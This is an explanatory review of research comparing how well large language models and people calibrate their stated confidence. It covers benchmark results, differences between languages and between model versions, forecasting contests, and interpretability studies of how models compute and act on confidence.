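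The hit rates also look odd. For all six models, the gap between the favourite rating and the hit rate grows by exactly 4 points from general knowledge to mathematics, and by exactly 4 more from mathematics to misconceptions. GPT-5.2's gaps are 6, 10 and 14 points, for example, and Gemini's are 17, 21 and 25. Separate measurements of six models would be very unlikely to show identical increases. The reversal therefore needs evidence from another source, and the same doubts apply to the paper's results on different scales.

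### Other comparisons on the same questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models use the scale differently. Its test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual chance from US life tables. The best possible guesses would be right 57% of the time on average, and most of the 11 models came close to that, so differences in knowledge hardly matter.

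| Model | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% |

Two models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3, were about equally accurate but 30 points apart in average confidence. Models also differed in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Haiku's overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point by which a question got harder, meaning it stated about the same confidence whether it had 1 year of leeway or 20. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence hardly rose, because its confidence fell almost as fast as its chance of being right.

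It is less clear whether Gemini's stated confidence should be discounted more than GPT's, because the ranking of the two families seems to depend on the questions. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard for a very hard exam of 2,500 questions and calculates a calibration error from the confidence each model states. According to a copy of the results from May 2026 in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46% of answers right with a calibration error of 51 points, while GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% right with an error of 38 points. That difference is in the same direction as Dai and Wang's reversal. But on the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench*, the expected calibration error was 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.07 to 0.08 for GPT-5, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

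Few studies publish how often answers are right at each level of stated confidence, which the hospital would need to know. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports these rates for a model with 8 billion parameters that predicts world events. Its answers were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. Below 50%, its stated confidence was nearly calibrated, so subtracting the same number of points at every level would not correct it.

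### Why models differ

Rounding is a smaller part of the explanation than it seems. Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that two open models assigned to possible ratings, and found over 90% of the probability on multiples of five. They suspect the models give these ratings more often because the numbers were common in their training text. But a model can round and still be well calibrated. In LifeEval, 90% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratings were multiples of five and its calibration error was 0.04, while only half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were multiples of five and its error was 0.10.

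It matters more which number a model gives by default, and whether it ever gives a different one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work on instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, these models gave near-maximum confidence in over 90% of replies, whether they were right or wrong. If such a model reports 95% confidence, the hospital learns little about whether the answer is right.

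Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably contributes too. Developers often reward the replies that human raters prefer. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters prefer an assured tone, this may teach a model to report more confidence than it should. Grimbly cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which training models to follow instructions raised their token probabilities in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy. Developers use different raters and rewards, and some may train for calibration directly, so their models could easily end up reporting confidence differently. But none of the comparisons above tests the same model before and after post-training, so they can't show how much of the difference post-training explains.

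Larger models often do better, but not always. In *ConfidenceBench*, every Claude Opus model had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet model of its generation. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, and Opus 4.5 had a higher calibration error than Sonnet 4.5 (0.14 against 0.11). In LifeEval, Llama 3.1 70B was overconfident by 18 points and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 11. *BAS* (2026), which scores confidence by how well it supports decisions about whether to answer, also found that the more accurate model doesn't always have the more reliable confidence.

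In LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six others, and their stated confidence followed the true chances much more closely (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. *ConfidenceBench* has a cleaner comparison, because it ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, while the calibration error barely changed (0.078, 0.067 and 0.076). More reasoning may help a model to solve the problem, and to tell which answers are right, without much changing how often it is right when it says 80%.

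### Does a new version keep the old meaning?

Developers replace models often, and a hospital that has learned what one version's 80% means will want to know whether it means the same in the next. There is little direct evidence on this, though *ConfidenceBench* did at least ask successive versions the same questions.

| Model line | Versions, oldest first | Share of answers right | Expected calibration error |
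|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 67%, 75%, 76% | 0.12, 0.14, 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 58%, 71%, 69% | 0.17, 0.11, 0.10 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3.1 | 69%, 83% | 0.20, 0.09 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points but the calibration error halved, and repeated runs varied far too little to explain this. A correction fitted to Opus 4.5 could easily have made Opus 4.6's calibration worse. Newer models are generally better calibrated, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash-Lite's confidence ratings clustered near 25% and between 80% and 100%, and had little to do with whether its answers were right. It isn't a direct successor to Flash, but a customer who chose it because it was newer and trusted its ratings would have been badly misled.

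The meaning of a stated confidence can also change because the model gets more answers right. A February 2026 copy of the leaderboard in *Humanity's Last Exam* lists GPT-5 Pro with 32% of answers right and a calibration error of 49 points. By May, GPT-5.4 Pro had 44% right and an error of 38 points. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus this error, so it was at most 81% for the older version and 82% for the newer one. GPT's average confidence may therefore have stayed about the same while its accuracy rose. Claude Opus's calibration error hardly changed over the same period, at 46 points for version 4.6 and 47 for version 4.7.

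These are all summary figures, so they don't show how the hit rate changed at 80% or 95% confidence. A model could keep the same calibration error while its overconfidence moved from one part of the scale to another. All the models in these comparisons also have newer successors, whose stated confidence may mean something different.

Related evidence suggests that changes between versions are common. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers, which is a different task from rating their own. Switching to a new version changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

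Confidence can drift within one conversation, and the direction varies by model. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 became significantly less confident over five turns, GPT-5.2 became slightly more confident (possibly by chance), and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same. Calibration error rose significantly for two of the three. If the hospital measured hit rates only on first replies, those rates might not hold by the fifth.

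### Token probabilities are not a common currency

Token probabilities also mean different things in different models, even though a model doesn't choose them the way it chooses a round number. Michael and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) encountered this problem in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, where they built systems that put a question to several small models and keep the answer with the highest score. One of their scores is the average log probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. The table shows these averages, converted back into ordinary probabilities, for four models answering trivia questions.

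| Model | Typical token probability | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 65% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 51% |

Gemma's typical score is higher than Llama 3.2 3B's, although Gemma gets fewer than half as many answers right. A system that keeps the answer with the highest raw score will tend to choose the model with the highest scores overall, whether or not that model is the best. Soiffer and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' training, architectures and vocabularies. Vocabulary matters because one model may write a name as a single token and another as three, so the same answer has a different number of token probabilities in each model.

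Their remedy was to measure each model's average score and its spread on practice questions, and then express every new score as a distance from that model's own average:

z = (score − model's average) ÷ model's standard deviation

This adjustment stops the system from picking a model merely because its scores run high. But it also gives every model an average score of zero, so the adjusted scores show whether an answer is unusually confident for that model, but not how good the model is. As a result, the system picks a weak model about as often as a strong one. In German-to-French translation, a pair of strong models scored 0.710 on a measure of output quality across all rates of handing questions to a larger model. Adding a much weaker third model lowered this to 0.676.

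Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers, because they depend on the preceding text. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. Michael and colleagues report this as a limitation of their comparison, in which the stated confidence of GPT-4o and two Llama models was about as well calibrated as their token probabilities, and often slightly better. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that neither measure was consistently better on their easier question sets. Some developers don't release token probabilities, so the hospital may have to use the model's stated confidence.

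### One model in several languages

The same stated confidence from a single version of a model can also have different hit rates in different languages. Grimbly's comparison of English with 16 African languages is an extreme example. Where the seven models gave usable ratings, they answered 71% of the questions correctly in English and 37% in the African languages. The calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.23 in English and 0.56 in the African languages.

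The models' average stated confidence was at most their accuracy plus their error, or 94% in English and 93% in the African languages. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely, these were their actual averages. They would then have stated almost the same confidence in both settings while being right about half as often in one as in the other.

Models are less accurate in African languages, and their token probabilities also do a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions that models could answer, starting with those where token probability was highest, before they made errors more often than they do in English. The share was 7.6%, but it would have been 51% if the token probabilities had ranked the same answers perfectly. The actual share was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most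 of the other languages.

Larger models don't close this gap. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. If a hospital upgraded its model because of English test results, the same stated confidence could therefore differ even more in meaning between English-speaking and Swahili-speaking patients. However, the seven models are all open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better.

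Confidence can also be too low in languages other than English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, 2026) tested three companies' services on sorting 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages. The services returned a probability for every possible category. The system acted on a request if the highest probability was at least 90% and otherwise passed it to a person. Even when a service classified a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. Requests that reached it were rarely misclassified, so speakers of other languages mostly faced delays rather than errors.

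Translating the requests into English nearly closed the gap Yao found at the 90% threshold. Translation helped much less with Grimbly's exam questions. It raised accuracy by 9 points but, at equal difficulty, removed only about a quarter of the gap in how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that machine-translates patients' notes for a model would still have to check the model's hit rates separately for each original language.

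## How do people and AI models compare on the same questions?

A hospital that uses both doctors and models also needs to know how a doctor's 80% confidence compares with a model's, which requires testing both on the same questions. Some studies that describe models as overconfident "like people" tested only models and took the human results from older psychology experiments.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

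Michael and colleagues also gave five other sets of questions to the 11 models that took their LifeEval test. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The models, from 2024 and 2025, ranged from Claude Haiku 3 to GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

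LifeEval shows the pattern more cleanly because only the difficulty changes. When a model's guess at a person's age at death had to be within one year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Difficulty is calculated from life tables, so luck can't create the effect the way it can in studies of people that use the same accuracy scores to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

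This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long found in people. No people took LifeEval, so the study shows that models make the same kind of error but not whether they make it to the same degree.

### Who responds more to difficulty?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, concluded that models respond less to difficulty than people do. They tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level. The table shows results for an easy set and a hard set, with the models rating their confidence in each answer. The confidence figures are calculated from the published accuracy and calibration errors, assuming the models were overconfident at every level on the hard set.

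| Model | Right, high-school biology | Average confidence | Right, expert chemistry | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 92–98% | 35% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90% | 87–92% | 32% | 84% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 88–92% | 31% | 81% |

Accuracy fell by about 60 points and confidence by about 10. However, the human figures come from an experiment that Moore and Healy published in 2008, and Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain its questions. People may have found it easier to tell which of those quizzes were hard.

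A rough comparison across studies suggests that how people compare with AI models depends on the generation of model. The human figure below comes from the trivia tests that Juslin and colleagues ran in their own laboratory, and it does not include their later correction for random error.

| Who answered | Rise in overconfidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, two-choice trivia | 6 points |
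| Three models from 2024, science questions | 8 to 9 points |
| Six chat models, LifeEval | 7 points |
| Five reasoning models, LifeEval | 2 points |

The reasoning models, which include DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than the people did. But difficulty was easier to judge in the models' task, because a guess is obviously less likely to be within one year of the truth than within 20, whereas trivia questions have no such obvious sign of difficulty.

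Models can also judge difficulty better when they don't have to answer. Xu and colleagues showed the models ten questions at a time and asked only how many they could get right. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error was 16 points, compared with 31 when it also answered the questions in the same reply. The other two models' errors fell by more than half. On high-school biology, calibration stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

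### Playing the expert

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three models estimated their scores higher as experts and lower as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. If a software company tells a model "You are an experienced radiologist", the model may therefore state more confidence without making better diagnoses. The hospital's record of how often the model is right at each confidence level would then no longer apply.

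Assigning the models a persona with a particular age, sex or race also changed their confidence. Llama and Claude became underconfident with every such persona, and more so as a woman than as a man, while GPT-4o changed little. The results by race are hard to use because the paper describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others in one place and as underconfident in another.

The researchers present the expert and layman results as a parallel to "overplacement", people's tendency to misjudge how they compare with others. The parallel is loose because people in the overplacement experiments estimated how well somebody else would do, whereas the models pretended to be somebody else and estimated their own scores. The model experiment shows that a role changes a model's estimate of its score, but no human participants played the same roles.

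### People and chatbots on five tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave online participants and the free versions of popular chatbots the same five tasks between late 2023 and March 2025. Both groups rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score.

Two of the tasks were forecasts. In the first, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, with about 50 taking part each week. They got 60.6% right and expected to get 58.7% right. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% and expected 65.7%.

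People's average was close to the truth partly because individual errors cancelled out. The typical person's estimate was 15.7 percentage points away from their own score, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would put even a perfectly calibrated forecaster off by around 10 points, so ChatGPT did about as well as such a forecaster would. But this result comes from only nine weekly rounds of predictions.

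The other forecasting task was to pick the winners of nine Oscars in 2024. ChatGPT-3.5's confidence separated its right picks from its wrong ones much better than people's did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.58. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's AUROC was also 0.58, although it picked more winners than ChatGPT-3.5 or people did. These results are less certain than they look because each chatbot predicted the same nine awards 15 times, so being rightly sure of one favorite counted repeatedly in its favor.

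In the remaining tasks, people and chatbots estimated their total score after a few practice questions and again when they had finished, with no feedback in between. One task was a drawing game in which they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Another had 22 trivia questions with answers that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The last had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't online.

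| Task | Who answered | Average right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing game (20), 2024 | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22), early 2025 | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
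| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University questions (30), March 2025 | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

In the drawing game, Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. ChatGPT-4 recognized as many sketches as people did, and its first estimate was as accurate as theirs on average, but it also became far too confident afterwards.

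People's estimates fell after every task. A general loss of confidence makes overconfident people more accurate, whether or not they have noticed which answers were weak. After the trivia task, people expected 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 they could expect from coin tosses. The drawing game is better evidence of insight, because the average estimate fell by only 0.2 sketches while the typical person's error shrank from 3.0 sketches to 2.4. People must have adjusted their estimates in different directions, and mostly the right ones.

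Some models did make better estimates after a task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved after both tasks it took, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improved after the trivia, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's got worse after the university questions. Results from free chatbots of 2024 and early 2025 are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Neither people nor chatbots were consistently better calibrated. In 24 comparisons, Cash and colleagues measured how far a chatbot's and people's estimated scores were from their real ones. The chatbot was closer in 13, people were closer in seven, and four showed no clear difference. The two Claude models were always closer than people, while the results for ChatGPT and Gemini depended on the task.

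How well confidence separated right from wrong answers depended more on the task than on who was answering. In the drawing game, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, and neither chatbot differed significantly from people. On the university questions, people and chatbots all scored between 0.52 and 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. On the trivia questions, people scored 0.50, and three of the four chatbots did somewhat better.

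### The same average can hide opposite errors

Suppose people and a model both take a quiz that is half literature and half science, and state 80% confidence in every answer.

| Topic | People's answers that are right | Model's answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 80% | 60% |
| Science | 60% | 80% |
| Whole quiz | 70% | 70% |

People and the model are both overconfident by 10 points on the whole quiz. People are perfectly calibrated on literature and overconfident by 20 points on science, while the model is overconfident by 20 points on literature and perfectly calibrated on science. Subtracting 10 points from every rating would correct both averages but leave all four topic figures wrong.

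Cash and colleagues calculated how overconfident people and chatbots were on each question, and checked whether both were overconfident on the same questions. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT were overconfident on largely the same words. Their overconfidence had a correlation of 0.91 across the 20 words, presumably because a bad sketch of an owl is hard for anyone to recognize. On the university questions, the correlations between people and the four chatbots ranged from 0.51 to 0.67.

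On the trivia questions, the correlations in overconfidence between people and chatbots ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. Knowing that people were too sure of their answer about home runs was therefore almost no help in predicting whether a chatbot was too sure of its own. Most pairs of chatbots had correlations between 0.41 and 0.83, so they tended to be too sure on the same questions. These figures come from only 22 questions, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, but trivia is closer than sketches to what people usually ask chatbots.

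School level is a poor guide to how difficult a question is for a model. When Xu and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet rate each answer, it got 52% of the college physics questions right and 49% of the high-school ones. A test that sorts questions by their difficulty for people may therefore group questions that are easy for a model with ones that are hard for it, which would partly explain why the model's confidence looks insensitive to difficulty.

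### A quiz written to mislead models

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live trivia matches between 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small Mistral-7B. Each question was a series of clues that got easier, and a team could interrupt with an answer at any point. Wrong answers lost points, so a good player interrupts only when confident enough.

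In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and marked when they would have interrupted. When their guesses were right, people were more than 50% likely to interrupt for most of each question, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were generally more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were better calibrated, even though the best models could answer more questions than most of the players.

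The question-writing process weakens this conclusion. The writers could see guesses by an older model, GPT-3.5, and rewrote clues until it answered incorrectly. Their instructions encouraged clues that made it confident in a wrong answer. Such clues make an agent look overconfident, as the question about where potatoes come from does, and the writers aimed them only at models. The interruptions also weren't statements of confidence, for people or for models. A model interrupted when its token probability passed a threshold that the researchers had set using older, easier questions, and a different threshold would have changed the results.

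The matches are more useful for showing where people and models go wrong. The players did best on literature, which was the worst or second-worst category for every model, while all the models did relatively well on science. Models were good with clues that named something specific, such as a protein or a neighborhood, and poor with descriptions, such as an account of a piece of music without its title. The models' wrong answers could be much further off than any player's. On a question about *Philosophical Investigations*, by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, their answers included "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". Listeners can usually expect a person's confident wrong answer to be at least the right kind of thing.

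### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems. People and AI systems give probabilities for the same events under the same scoring rule. The outcomes aren't known when they answer, so nobody can choose questions that one side has already got wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest called FutureEval between ten professional forecasters and the ten bots (programs built around AI models) that did best on other questions. It combines each team's forecasts into one.

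For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave 72%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72 ÷ 0.80), or −10.5.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
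|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest gap as 0.26 points per question. That is the difference between 80% and 79.8%, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

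Two teams can tie on average and still give different probabilities. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the totals were nearly even. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, although the comparison included only nine multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions.

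A tie also doesn't show that the two teams were equally well calibrated, because this score, like the Brier score, rewards being right more often as well as good calibration. A professional who gives 70% to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has a Brier score of 0.21. A bot that gives 90% to each of 100 answers and gets 75 right has the same Brier score, although it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

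Telling such cases apart would require comparing the hit rates of people and bots at each level of probability. One season has too few questions for that. The spring contest compared the teams on 63 yes-or-no questions, about six for each 10-point band of probability.

A bot's forecast also differs from a model's stated confidence. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result to improve calibration, and cap it to keep it away from 0% and 100%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier contests, reports that in fall 2025 this extra processing raised the scores of the top five bots that used it by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus also enters simple bots that all use the same prompt, and in spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten. The contests show that people and AI systems can now forecast about equally well, but a hospital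 that asks a model for a percentage gets a number without these adjustments.

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two groups were probably level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its experience with AI models is a small sample.

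*The copier line* describes a more basic problem, which is that forecasters can copy a probability instead of estimating one. On the part of ForecastBench that uses prediction markets, where people bet on events, forecasters could see the current market price, which works as a ready-made probability. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. If a person and a model both copy a market's 80%, they will have the same hit rate, whatever either knows about the event. This problem doesn't arise when a doctor and a model look at the same X-ray, because they have no market price to copy.

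## Does confidence come from the same kind of process in people and models?

Two forecasters can both say 80%, one by copying the number from a betting market and the other by working it out from the news. A doctor and a model that look at the same X-ray and both say "pneumonia, 80%" might also have reached that number in different ways. Even if they have been right equally often so far, how each reaches the number affects how often each will be right with a different group of patients.

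### Where people's confidence comes from

On the simplest account, people's confidence reflects the strength of the evidence behind their decision. Someone judging which of two lights is brighter gathers evidence for each, picks the one with more, and feels more confident the larger the difference. Psychologists call this a first-order account because the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence.

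First-order accounts, in which confidence is only the strength of the signal behind a decision, make it hard to explain how people catch their own mistakes. A typist, for example, often knows she has hit the wrong key before she looks at the screen. Second-order accounts add a separate evaluation of the decision, which can use other information, including information that arrives afterwards. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that researchers typically think human confidence rests on a second-order evaluation.

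People also rely on cues. An answer that comes to mind quickly and easily feels right. It usually is, but people who are asked where potatoes come from easily think of Ireland, which is wrong. The psychologist Asher Koriat has proposed that people feel certain when the candidate answers they generate agree with one another. Listeners use cues too, including how long a speaker takes to respond. A patient may reasonably trust a doctor less if she hesitates, but a chatbot may pause only because its servers are busy.

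### Four signals in a model

Researchers treat at least four things in a language model as signs of confidence:

1. The token probability of the answer.
2. Internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.
3. Agreement between repeated answers. A model that names the same disease in nine of ten attempts is presumably surer than one that names five different diseases.
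4. Stated confidence, which is itself text that the model generates. The model produces "80%" the same way it produces "pneumonia", by choosing likely next tokens, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number matches the other signals.

These signals can differ greatly within one model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compared them in Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.70, and the best probe of the model's activations reached 0.84. The activations therefore held information about which answers were wrong that the stated confidence did not convey.

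The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that isn't a fair comparison. The score is based on how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key, rather than how many agreed with one another. These can differ because a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

Steyvers and Peters point out that measuring agreement between a model's repeated answers resembles Koriat's theory of human certainty. But in Koriat's theory the person compares their own candidate answers, whereas a researcher usually compares the model's.

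### Stated confidence against the internal signals

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight sets of questions with fixed options, the models chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Across questions, the correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen option averaged 0.135. With a correlation that low, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

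The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers averaged the results for each combination of model, task and prompt. This was largely because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to act as assistants, scored higher on both measures than base models, which lack this training. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was practically zero. Their stated confidence was also worse calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.29 compared with 0.19 for the base models.

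The correlation is weak partly because a model that rates nearly everything 9 or 10 leaves little variation to compare. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". It can carry some information about which answers are safer to trust, but readers can't treat the numbers as probabilities without checking them.

The mismatch also appears in larger models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well the firmness of a model's wording matches the agreement between its repeated answers. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to agreement scores 0.5. State-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

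In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause of this gap inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in which shifting the model's activations raises the probe's prediction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

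Directions at right angles can still carry related information, just as height and weight rise together although a graph puts them on perpendicular axes. Miao and Ungar got more persuasive evidence by pushing the activations along the confidence direction. They adjusted the push for each question so that the stated confidence would match the first probe's prediction of accuracy. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 15 points to 4 in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The activations evidently contained much of what the models needed to state their confidence well, at least when read by a probe trained on questions with known answers.

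Miao and Ungar also argue that reasoning about a problem corrupts the confidence signal. When the prompt asked Qwen only to rate its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked Qwen to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers recorded the activations before Qwen had written anything. The reasoning hadn't started, so the reversal must come from asking for both tasks at once.

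Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a closer connection between a model's answer and the confidence it states. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, showing it a question and its own earlier answer and asking for a confidence rating. They traced where the rating comes from by changing the activations at one position in the text at a time. A confidence signal formed at the line break just after the answer and reached the position where the model writes its rating only in later layers. When they replaced the line-break activations for a question the model was confident about with those from a question it was unsure of, the rating fell, even though the prompt had not changed.

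The activations at the line break also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probability did not. The rating therefore reflects more than the signal that produced the answer, which makes it look more like human confidence as second-order accounts describe it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that models evaluate themselves in this way automatically, whereas Steyvers and Peters had suggested that they might not do so unless prompted.

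### Do models act on their confidence?

A rat that is sure of its choice waits longer for its food, and Steyvers and Peters write that this waiting time follows the same patterns as the confidence people and monkeys report. Researchers can give models a similar test by letting them decline to answer.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B use confidence to decide when to decline a question. The models first had to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o tended to decline the questions it had been less confident about in the first round, with a tipping point at about 77% confidence. The researchers measured confidence as token probability, corrected using a separate set of questions.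 This measure predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline far better than the questions' difficulty did.

Declining didn't help GPT-4o much. It got 64% of all the questions right in the first round, and after declining 57% of them, it got 69% of the rest right. Declining at random would have left its accuracy at about 64%. GPT-4o does seem to act on its confidence, but its choices about when to decline were only loosely related to whether it would have been right.

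To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. This doesn't settle whether confidence caused the change, because the researchers found the direction of the push by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions where the preference was slight. Pushing along that direction should change how often Gemma declines whether or not the direction represents confidence in being right.

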